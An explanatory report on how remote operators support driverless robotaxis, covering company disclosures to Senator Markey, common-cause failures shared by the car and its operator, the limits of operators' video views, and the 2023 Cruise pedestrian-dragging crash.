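# Remote robotaxi operators who see only through the car's own sensors and data link

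## How remote operators support a driverless taxi

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Waymo is the leading provider in the United States, and Tesla, Zoox and several smaller companies run or test their own services. All of them also pay remote operators in distant offices to help when the software can't handle a situation. An operator sees the street only through the car's cameras and other sensors. The sensor data reaches the operator over a link, which is the whole path through the modem, mobile network, internet and company servers.

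Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company with uncrewed vehicles on public roads has some form of remote operator. The companies differ in how much of the driving they let the operator do, and they and their critics disagree about what to call the operator's role.

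### Assistance, driving and the safe stop

The usual terms come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International last revised in 2021. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's two main definitions. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a vehicle in driverless operation by a person elsewhere, so that the trip can continue when the automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task by a remote driver.

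The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, controlling speed, spotting objects and events, recognising what they are, responding to them and planning manoeuvres. Under this definition, a person could do part of the task without touching a wheel, which has caused much of the current dispute.

An ADS works only inside its operational design domain, the places and conditions its makers designed it for. Shi and colleagues describe remote operation as a way to keep a driverless service going when a car reaches a limit of that domain mid-trip. If help doesn't come or doesn't work, the car should reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

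### One request, from start to finish

Much of what is public about operators' daily work comes from letters that seven companies sent to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, in February and March 2026. The published collection begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a driverless truck company, followed by replies from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo's older explainer, *Fleet response* (2024), gives a good example to trace.

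If a Waymo car's automated driving system (ADS) can't determine which lane is closed by oddly placed cones at a construction site, it sends a request to a remote operator, whom Waymo calls an agent. Agents do not watch cars continuously, so their help depends on the ADS detecting that it has a problem. Koopman shows how this can go wrong with the example of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco that struck a pedestrian and sent a crash alert to its operations centre. The car began pulling over without waiting for a reply, with the pedestrian trapped underneath, so the operators had no chance to step in.

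Waymo told Markey in a letter that its ADS sends requests in ambiguous situations even when it could confidently proceed. This is broader than J3016's description of a situation the ADS "cannot manage", and it makes a raw count of requests harder to interpret.

Companies differ in what the car does while it waits. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops first, then sends the operator the scene and a proposed plan. A Waymo car keeps driving, or at least keeps computing what to do. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Transmission takes a fraction of a second, so most of that time must be spent assigning the request, looking at the scene and replying. Waymo also says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before any agent answers.

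There is at least one exception, in which the operator gives permission and "advice" seems the wrong word. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that when a traffic light has lost power, its car treats the junction as a four-way stop, but may also request confirmation that it can go, and then waits until an agent replies. The reply usually comes promptly, but during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, some cars sat at junctions because it didn't.

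In the cone example, Waymo's software passes the request to an available agent who is certified for that type of question. The agent sees live feeds from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D drawing of what the ADS has detected. The question is often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. Here, the agent is asked which lane the cones close. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. In the hardest cases, the agent proposes a path for the car to follow.

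The ADS then checks the answer against its current sensor data and can reject it. Waymo's letter cites a video in which an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. The car moves once the road clears. The agent, meanwhile, returns to a pool and takes the next request from another car.

If the remote operator's answer doesn't free the car, someone has to fetch it. A roadside crew can drive it away by hand, while Waymo's Event Response Team, a more senior group based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. Sending people is slow in a fast-moving situation. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a shooting in early 2026 exposed the limits of remote supervision when a car or the public needs urgent intervention.

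If the link drops while an operator is helping, the companies intend the car to manage alone. Zoox says its car would pull over automatically to reach a minimal risk condition, Motional describes a controlled stop, and Waymo says its car would keep driving until it found a suitable place to pull over. The companies' letters describe how the cars are designed to respond but include no test results.

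### What each company lets its operators do

The seven letters describe jobs that sound alike until one gets to Tesla's.

| Company | What a remote operator may do | Remote driving? | Where operators work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice after a trigger from the truck | No | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | No | Michigan |
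| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions, indicate lanes, propose paths | No, though it has an unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | United States |

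Tesla's operators also work from a queue of requests and handle most of them as other companies' operators do. But they can also nudge the car a short distance forward or backward, reboot its systems and change its destination. If all of that fails, they can take direct control. Tesla's letter says they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, after which the software caps its speed at 10 mph, but elsewhere it says direct input can start only from a standstill. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of a bad spot without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This is remote driving under J3016's definition, and Tesla doesn't really dispute that.

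From outside, it can be impossible to tell which mode is in use. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Junko Yoshida, a journalist who covers the industry, describes a Tesla robotaxi that drove into an Austin construction zone in February 2026. It took roughly four minutes to back up, edge forward and get out, while workers moved their heavy machines aside. The passenger had a support person on the line throughout, but Yoshida could not establish who or what had been driving.

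Waymo says it has never used remote driving. However, if a car is stuck in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, no one had used this tool outside training. Choosing when a car moves and at what angle is quite close to driving, even at walking pace, so the difference between Waymo and Tesla is slightly less clear than it appears in the table.

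Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the agents as overseeing the robotaxis, which suggests that they monitor the cars more closely than Waymo says they do.

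The ratio of one agent per 43 cars also dates from when Waymo's service was smaller. In February, Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week across six cities. By August, it was sending cars to 15 cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In September, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Anyone relying on the ratio may want to ask Waymo for the current one.

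### What Markey asked, and what the companies withheld

Markey's inquiry began on 3 February 2026 with a letter to each of the seven companies. The letter asked 14 questions, including how often operators step in, where they work, what qualifies them, how long signals take and how the company secures the connection. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions in March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the results on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report is a critic's document, and the press release announcing it also announced a coming bill on operators' location, qualifications and latency (the delay over the link). But the office published the companies' letters in full alongside the report, so readers can check most of the findings.

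Every company refused to disclose how often its operators intervene. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility called its figures confidential and argued that companies measure different things, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests a trade secret and "not material" to how well its automated driving system performs.

May Mobility is partly right. A Waymo request that resolves itself in two seconds is so different from a Motional request from a stationary car that counting them together would reveal little. However, Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would come close to showing how much the operator matters, but no company supplied it.

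The companies offered only trends. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but the total number of interactions is unknown. California's regulator defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo reports these stops each quarter but claims confidentiality over those reports too.

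Waymo's staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how many requests for help its cars send per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 34 rides. If each request took 30 seconds to answer (an assumption, since Waymo says only "seconds"), agents working without a pause could handle three or four requests per ride. The true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to that limit.

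The inquiry also found that about half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use overseas agents. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had disclosed the Philippine operation at a Senate hearing on 4 February. Markey's office objects that these agents hold Philippine driving licences, that the longer data route adds delay, and that foreign law may govern the data. Waymo answers that it trains the agents on local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks.

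Miller (2026), in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, complained that people greeted the testimony at the hearing with "gotcha" satisfaction, as though Waymo had confessed to something shameful. The complaint seems fair as far as the mere existence of remote help goes. Whether the operator's location matters probably depends on the question. An operator in Arizona seems no better placed than one abroad to decide which lane some cones close, but when the answer depends on American traffic law, a licence from another country is a weaker guarantee that the operator knows it.

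### Advice or driving

According to Tesla's letter, its operators are responsible for "safe trip progression" once the ADS requests help, and may drive as a last resort. The other six companies broadly agree that the operator supplies information or advice, while the ADS performs the driving task, checks whatever it receives and stays in control of the car. Zoox goes furthest, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the operator's picture of the scene is out of date. Waymo adds that it had the testing firm TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, partly to confirm that the work counts as remote assistance and not remote driving. TÜV SÜD used a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Aurora says in its letter that it led the drafting of the document's definitions. The audit is therefore evidence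 that Waymo follows the industry's definition, but not that the definition is a good one.

Koopman thinks a remote operator's responsibility for safety depends on "whether the remote operator's decision can cause harm to road users", not on whether there is a remote steering wheel. Operators may have to decide what an oddly placed signal means, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, when a car may enter the opposing lane, and whether it is safe to move after a crash. In this view, anyone whose answer settles such questions has a safety duty, whatever the job is called. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman says more bluntly that assistants perform parts of the driving task. The post splits the work into six roles (operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer), each with its own part in safety.

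J3016 doesn't settle this. Recognising a red light is part of the dynamic driving task, which supports Koopman's view. But Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that treats classifying objects and reading hand gestures as remote assistance. Their own framework classifies the control centre's input by how the vehicle's software processes it, so input that goes into the ADS's own planning counts as assistance.

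Koopman has good reason to doubt that the software's check will always catch a remote operator's wrong answer. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. Federal investigators have since linked another wrong answer to a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Austin.

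These two incidents suggest that the ADS's check on the operator is weakest on the very point that prompted the request. If a cyclist is in the proposed path, the sensors detect the cyclist whatever the operator says, so the ADS can overrule the operator. But if the ADS sends a request because it could not tell whether a light was red, it has little evidence of its own to check the answer against. Two incidents are too few to establish a rate, and Waymo can fairly say that most requests never need a human answer, but the weakness remains for those that do.

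The label also affects who is responsible for a mistake. Koopman objects that a person can give information that directly causes a crash and bear no responsibility, because responsibility officially stays with the computer. Susanna Gallun, an attorney at the University of Texas at Austin whom Yoshida interviewed, finds that state laws differ. Texas treats the ADS as the operator, which pushes a victim towards a product-liability claim. Under Alabama's statute on commercial vehicles, a person who operates a vehicle remotely is legally its operator and has a driver's ordinary duties. Neither approach clearly covers someone who only clicked "proceed".

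Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if the computer was given bad advice, because it accepted that advice. If the computer can't cope, he thinks it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. The six companies that rule out remote driving insist that the ADS is always in charge of a driverless car, so they ought to accept his view of the manufacturer's responsibility. In a later post, *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman sets the label aside and asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe as a combined system.

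## Listing what the car and its operator share

Answering Koopman's question about the combined system requires considering the car and the operator together. If the ADS and the operator each fail in one difficult situation in a hundred, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in ten thousand, but this is valid only if their failures are unrelated. The car and the operator have a lot in common, including the cameras they both rely on.

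*A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, a study for the research organisation MITRE (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), contrasts remote robotaxi operation with aviation. An air traffic controller talks to a pilot in the cockpit who can take over by hand, whereas a driverless car has no such person aboard.

### From the lens to the brakes

The simplest way to find the parts that the car and its operator share is to follow one image from the car to the operator and the answer back. Shi and colleagues describe most of the steps. A camera records the street. Software on the car compresses the image, because raw sensor data is too large to send, and the modem transmits it over the mobile network. The image then passes through the company's servers to the operator's workstation, which decodes and displays it. The operator looks at the image, decides on an answer and clicks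 to send it to the car.

The workstation then encodes the click and sends it back to the car, where software translates it into a form the ADS can use. Advice reaches the steering and brakes through the ADS's perception or planning, while a remote driver's command goes straight to the controllers or actuators.

| Part | What the ADS loses if it fails | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | Its view of the street | The same view |
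| Onboard computer and power | The ability to drive | The video, and any way to get an answer to the car |
| Modem | The ability to ask for help | All contact with that car |
| Mobile network | The ability to ask for help, often for many cars nearby | All contact with those cars |
| Company servers | The route to an operator, possibly for the whole fleet | The queue of requests |
| Operator's screen and controls | One operator's answer | The ability to see or reply |
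| Steering and brakes | The ability to carry out a decision | The same |

Only the operator's screen and controls are entirely separate from what the ADS relies on, and even their failure leaves the car without an answer from the operator. But the ADS doesn't need every part equally. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that the ADS can usually keep driving without a connection, while the operator can do nothing without one. A failed modem may therefore go unnoticed until the car needs help.

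Losing the link is most dangerous while the operator is giving that help. In Brettin and colleagues' example, an operator guides a car through a construction site outside the ADS's operational design domain. If the connection fails there, the operator can't control the car, and the ADS may be unable to stop it safely.

Some design choices reduce the overlap. Shi and colleagues mention extra cameras for the operator and a separate onboard safety unit with its own computing power. Waymo wrote to Markey that its ADS has redundant computers and sensors, which should help when one breaks. Anyone filling in the table for a real car would still need to check whether the operator's video shares a processor and power supply with the driving software.

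### How one fault defeats two safeguards

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables two safeguards meant to cover for each other. Nuclear engineers have studied the problem since at least the 1970s, because a second emergency generator adds little protection if the same mistake can disable both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) divides it into a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. If the cause is mud on a lens, the coupling factor is that the automated driving system and the operator both use that lens.

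A fault tree makes the effect visible. As *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) explains, an analyst starts from a known hazard at the top and works down to the failures that could combine to produce it. Here is a small one for a car that needs help:

```
Nobody resolves the situation
  AND (both must happen)
  |
  +-- The ADS fails
  |     OR (either is enough)
  |     +-- a: its own fault, e.g. it misreads a hand signal
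  |     +-- c: a shared fault, e.g. mud on the camera
  |
  +-- The operator fails
        OR (either is enough)
        +-- b: the operator's own fault, e.g. a wrong click
        +-- c: the same shared fault
```

The shared fault, c, appears on both branches, so it can cause both to fail by itself. The expression "(a or c) and (b or c)" reduces to "c, or both a and b".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* and *b* are unrelated and each occur in 1% of difficult situations, while *c*, the shared fault, occurs in 0.1%. Then *a* and *b* coincide in only 0.01%, and the total rate of joint failure is about 0.11%. The shared fault is a tenth as common as either of the others, but it causes about ten-elevenths of the joint failures. An analyst who measured the ADS and the operator separately would find that each fails about 1.1% of the time. Multiplying those figures gives a joint failure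 rate of 0.012%, roughly a ninth of the true rate.

One cause can make the safeguards fail in different ways. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* uses "common mode" for systems that fail identically, perhaps because they run the same software, and "common cause" for failures with the same underlying origin. Glare could be a common cause, making the ADS brake for a nonexistent obstacle and the operator miss a real one.

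A shared cause of failure may also be a working practice, which no wiring diagram will show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of poor control of procedures, which might leave one valve with a badly set switch and its twin with badly installed packing. An inspector who checked only the second valve's switch would wrongly conclude that the first failure was isolated. For a robotaxi, the list should probably include the crew that cleans and calibrates the sensors, and any software release that changes both the driving system and the operator's display.

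The Commission's analysts also do not treat a successful test of the surviving component as proof that it was never at risk. By the same reasoning, one operator's prompt response on a clear day is little evidence of how the next operator will perform in a storm.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that common causes can weaken redundancy, layers of protection and fail-safe designs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) would let developers claim credit for redundant channels in their validation targets, but only if they verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistics. A company that wants credit for its remote operators should have to meet the same condition.

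The ATLAS particle detector at CERN has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). A remote operator who relies on the ADS's cameras and computer has far less independence from the ADS.

### Three patterns to look for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes dependence that arises when components have a common design or environment, when systems rely on the same support, or when one event affects several things at once. A version of each can arise between a robotaxi and its operator.

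The car and its operator can be misled by the same data. If a camera feed freezes or a smear hides a cyclist, the operator may give a prompt, confident and wrong answer. The mistake is hard to spot from the outside because every part of the link is working. Rudin and colleagues recommend several types of sensor with overlapping views, and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which bad data from one sensor set off a flight-control system. Extra sensors help the operator, however, only if their data reaches the screen.

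A pedestrian whom the ADS missed will be absent from the operator's 3D drawing of detected objects but may be plain in the video, so the video gives the operator a better way to check the ADS. Shi and colleagues also note that an operator who declares an area drivable may lead the ADS to ignore an object it had detected there. An operator with a bad picture could therefore remove the check that would have caught their own mistake.

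The link can also be down when the car needs help. This is sometimes a coincidence, but the same problem may also cause both. Rudin and colleagues observe that a large crowd can make mobile connections unreliable, and an ADS might need advice on a crowded street. A power fault in the car could stop both the ADS and the modem, so that no request goes out. Rudin and colleagues therefore want cars to have several separate ways to raise an alert.

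A second mobile network helps with some of this, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the connection still depends on masts and on how busy the network is, neither of which the car's maker controls. Tesla told Markey in its letter that it checks the connection's quality before accepting a command. That is a sensible precaution against acting on bad commands, but it doesn't help when the car needs a response from the operator and the connection is poor.

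Finally, one event can both increase requests for help and reduce the capacity to answer them. A small pool of agents can serve a large fleet only because the cars rarely all need help at once. In a city-wide power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025, the fleet can face hundreds of dark traffic lights within minutes. The power cut may also weaken the mobile network just as more cars try to send video through it. Waymo has four operator centres in separate places, which protects it if one fails but doesn't add agents when many cars in one city need help at once.

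### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a fleet sends 100,000 requests for help in a year and the link is down 0.5% of the time. If outages are unrelated to when cars need help, 500 of those requests go unanswered.

Now suppose that 2,000 of those requests arise in crowds, storms and power cuts that take the link down 40% of the time. That adds 800 unanswered requests. The other 98,000 still meet the ordinary outage rate and produce 490, so the total is 1,290. As a formula, with *N* requests, a share *s* of them in bad events, an ordinary outage rate *q* and an outage rate *r* during the events:

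unanswered requests = *N* × [(1 − *s*) × *q* + *s* × *r*]

The same formula shows which improvements would help. All the inputs below are invented.

| Assumption | Unanswered requests |
|---|---|
| Need and outage are unrelated | 500 |
| 2% of requests arise in events that take the link down 40% of the time | 1,290 |
| As above, but with the ordinary outage rate halved | 1,045 |
| As above, but with the outage rate halved in the events only | 890 |
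| A second link that fails independently on ordinary days, but together with the first in the events | About 802 |

In the last row, the second link cuts the ordinary failures from 490 to between two and three but leaves all 800 of the others. A company could truthfully report that its two links almost never fail together on an ordinary day, and still leave those 800 requests unanswered.

An uptime figure would also hide the problem. If the bad events took up 0.1% of operating time, the link would be down about 0.54% of the time overall, barely worse than the original 0.5%, but 1.29% of requests would go unanswered. It is therefore better to ask a company what share of its requests went unanswered than how often its link was down.

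The 800 unanswered requests also come in clusters. If there were ten such events in the year, each would leave an average of 80 requests unanswered in the same place at about the same time. Roadside crews can probably cope with 490 scattered failures over a year, but 80 in one evening would be much harder to handle.

These numbers count only requests lost to a dead link. They exclude slow or wrong answers, even to the 1,200 requests that get through during the bad events, when operators are busiest, so 1,290 is too low as a count of failed help. But many unanswered requests don't lead to a crash, because the problem resolves itself or the car waits safely.

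### What the human does not share

The operator is still useful despite relying on the car's sensors and data link, because a person has some abilities that the ADS lacks. Those abilities are the best reason to have an operator.

An operator can draw on general knowledge, for example by guessing from stewards and barriers that a concert is about to end. Rudin and colleagues suggest that an operator who spots a large crowd could foresee trouble with the mobile network and ask a shift manager to keep other cars away. That would prevent a common-cause failure, provided someone is looking at the street before the link fails.

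People also recognise objects differently from the ADS. Shi and colleagues use the example of a shadow or road marking that the ADS mistakes for an obstacle. A person looking at the same pixels may see at once that there is nothing to hit. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) lists object detection, localisation and planning among the causes of failure that a remote human could potentially resolve. In the California reports it draws on for 2014 to 2020, path planning accounts for 7,507 disengagements (cases where automated driving had to stop) and perception for 1,320. Those were older test cars, so the proportions may not hold today, but an operator would probably help most when planning fails and the cameras are clear.

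The same paper's examples of object-detection failures include difficult weather and false alarms caused by lighting. A remote operator may well recognize a false alarm, but heavy rain on the lens degrades the operator's view too.

The operator also has the advantage of time to look again. If the car is stationary, the operator can study the scene or rewind the video to find where a pedestrian went. This helps less if the car is still moving or the queue is long, and replaying the footage can't show anything the camera didn't record.

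The operator can also telephone the police, a roadside crew or a construction manager to reach someone who sees the street directly, without the car's cameras or modem. This may be the operator's most independent source of information, though a call to a mobile phone at the scene could fail if the mast that serves the car is overloaded. The operator also needs the authority and time to make the call. Motional's remote agents see only through the exterior sensors and cameras and cannot hear the cabin, so if a passenger can see what is blocking the road, someone else has to pass that on.

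## Checking what the operator can and cannot see

A remote operator's knowledge of the world is useful only if the relevant part of the street appears on the screen. In remote assistance, the operator's job is mostly to look at the scene. Hans and Walter (2025) write in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that the operator's input "merely replaces the perception input", while the ADS still plans and drives. If the operator misses a pedestrian, the ADS may plan a route as though nobody were there.

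### From the street to the screen

Every car has ground that its cameras don't cover, mostly because its own body is in the way. Take a camera 6 feet above the road and 5 feet behind the front edge of a bonnet that is 3 feet high (invented dimensions). The lowest line of sight that clears the bonnet meets the road some way ahead of the car:

blind distance = bonnet height × setback ÷ (camera height − bonnet height) = 3 × 5 ÷ (6 − 3) = 5 feet

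The operator can still see the upper half of an adult standing in the blind strip next to the bumper. Someone lying down is only about a foot high and is completely hidden within about 3 feet of the bumper. A second camera low in the bumper would cover the strip, but not the ground under the car.

Dirt on a shared camera lens spoils the picture for both the ADS and the operator. Darkness can affect them differently, because many robotaxis also carry lidar, which measures distance with its own laser pulses. The ADS may detect a shape that is only a black patch in the operator's video. The operator also has to judge how dark a street is from video, which is a poor guide. In a crash investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with its California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent declined to judge the lighting from the car's footage, because cameras and human eyes respond to light differently.

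The operator also sees less detail than someone at the kerb. Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 120-degree view, which is 16 pixels per degree. A person with normal eyesight can resolve about 60 points per degree, so the operator starts with roughly a quarter of the detail. A pedestrian 1.5 feet wide and 100 feet away is about 14 pixels across, or 7 if the software halves the resolution to save bandwidth. With the same halving, a half-inch chain 20 feet away shrinks from two pixels to one, and compression could easily smooth it away.

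The chain is a realistic example. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes two Tesla robotaxis that drove into chains at car park entrances, one in Austin in September 2025 and one in Dallas in May 2026. Tesla's software was driving both times, but an operator watching a compressed feed might not have avoided the chains either.

A lower frame rate means more time passes between the images the operator sees. A car travelling at 30 mph moves about 1.5 feet between frames at 30 frames per second, but almost 9 feet at 5. Even when the robotaxi is stationary, a cyclist passing at 12 mph moves about 3.5 feet between frames at the lower rate, which makes the cyclist's speed and direction harder to judge.

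A flat screen also removes two of the cues people use to judge distance: the difference between what their two eyes see and the shift in the view when they move their head. Kerbs and slopes are probably the hardest to judge. Sound may be missing too, depending on the system. The operator also can't feel a wheel go over something, as a driver in the car would, and has to notice a jolt in the picture instead.

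*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a workstation that its owners normally use to run real vehicles on public roads. Four wall monitors show maps, vehicle data and camera feeds from four vehicles. A 49-inch curved monitor on the desk shows the speed and the front and rear views of the vehicle the operator is driving. An operator concentrating on the desk monitor could miss something that appears clearly, but only on the wall. Shi and colleagues add that software at the workstation may alter the sensor data before displaying it. Anyone checking a company's system should therefore ask for a recording of the operator's screen, since the car's stored footage may be sharper and more complete than what the workstation displayed.

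### Experiments with remote operators

Researchers call the operator's grasp of the scene "situation awareness." They often use the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which has three levels, each dependent on the one below. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies the model to remote operators. If a pedestrian is crossing the car's lane, the operator must first notice the pedestrian, then understand that the person is in the car's way, and then predict what will happen next. Remote work makes the first step harder because the operator perceives everything indirectly and late.

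The same paper cites a 2001 experiment in which remote observers who relied on video did poorly at orienting themselves and at identifying objects. Video has improved a great deal since then, so the result on identifying objects may be out of date. Better resolution helps less when an operator has just connected to a car on an unfamiliar street and has to work out which way it is facing.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance as ways for remote operators to guide automated vehicles through road works. Each of the 23 participants tried all three methods, with up to four vehicles needing help at once. Handling four vehicles makes situation awareness demanding, because the operator has to build a new picture of the street for each one while the other three scenes keep changing.

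*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) addresses the missing sense of touch. Participants monitored a simulated ground vehicle with eight possible hazard positions around it and a simulated aircraft with 14 positions at three altitudes. They received warnings on screens, through a vibrating wearable device, or both. After each trial, they reported the hazards they had perceived and rated their awareness and workload.

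Hazard reports are more useful than self-ratings of awareness for judging a backup. An operator who never noticed a cyclist has no reason to give a low rating, so self-ratings can be highest when the operator has missed a hazard. A vibrating warning also depends on a sensor having detected the hazard. If the ADS produces the warning, the operator will get none for a pedestrian the ADS has missed.

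Another limitation is that the workstation study used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to avoid putting anyone at risk. A simulator's cameras have no mud or failing pixels unless someone adds them, so the results may overstate how well a real operator would perform on a wet night.

The number of trials also matters, because the misses that cause crashes should be rare. Suppose 23 operators each faced one hazard in each of eight positions and missed none. If those 184 trials are treated as independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that operators overlook fewer than one hazard in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. A company with thousands of requests a day could run such a test by inserting recorded scenes with known hazards into operators' training queues.

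### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

There is an unusually detailed public record of the incident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise commissioned two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told regulators and one by Exponent into the technical causes.

Neither report is neutral. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports into one timeline and recommends assuming that both put Cruise in the best possible light.

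At about 9:29 pm, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph, and it ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath.

Exponent traced the second movement to the software misclassifying the collision. Cruise's software located a collision by checking where its tracked objects had been just before the impact. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

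A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The milder response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

Exponent found no fault in the car's sensors, computers or software that could have contributed to the incident. On the morning of the crash, the car requested recalibration of its right front camera, and Cruise's staff cleaned the sensors and confirmed the calibration.

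The left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The ADS briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. A person looking at that view would probably have understood at once what was happening. The table shows what Cruise's remote staff in Arizona received and when, based on Exponent's timings, Koopman's timeline and the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

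| Time after impact | The car | The remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | Stops | No recorded connection yet |
| 1.83 seconds | Starts to pull over, dragging the woman | No recorded connection yet |
| "Within seconds" | Sends a first clip | Three seconds of low-resolution video from four views, with sound |
| Within 5 seconds | Still pulling over | Connected to slightly delayed live video and sound, in Koopman's reading |
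| 5.8 seconds | Begins its final stop after detecting mismatched wheel speeds | Connected |
| 8.8 seconds | Comes to rest | Connected |
| About 3 minutes | Stationary | A sharper 14-second clip from nine views, without sound or the dragging |

The 45-second video that includes the dragging became available at 2:14 am, almost five hours after the crash. Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28 am.

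Koopman says the first clip covered just the collision, while Luu says it covered the three seconds immediately after. If Luu is right, the last second or so of the clip showed the dragging.

The staff's observations are harder to establish. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them about a week later. According to the employee's notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Cruise had laid off both staff members by the time Quinn Emanuel learned of them. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. An agent who worked that evening told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked for their account (*In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, 2024).

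It is unclear when remote assistance connected to the car. Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that, according to a report at a crisis meeting, the car had moved before remote assistance connected. Koopman interprets the evidence as showing that staff connected while the car was still moving.

On either account, the staff could not have prevented the dragging from starting, though they might have shortened it slightly. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. An operator who connected five seconds after the impact, with a stop button and no delay on the link, would have pressed the button at seven or eight seconds. The car was already slowing by then, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

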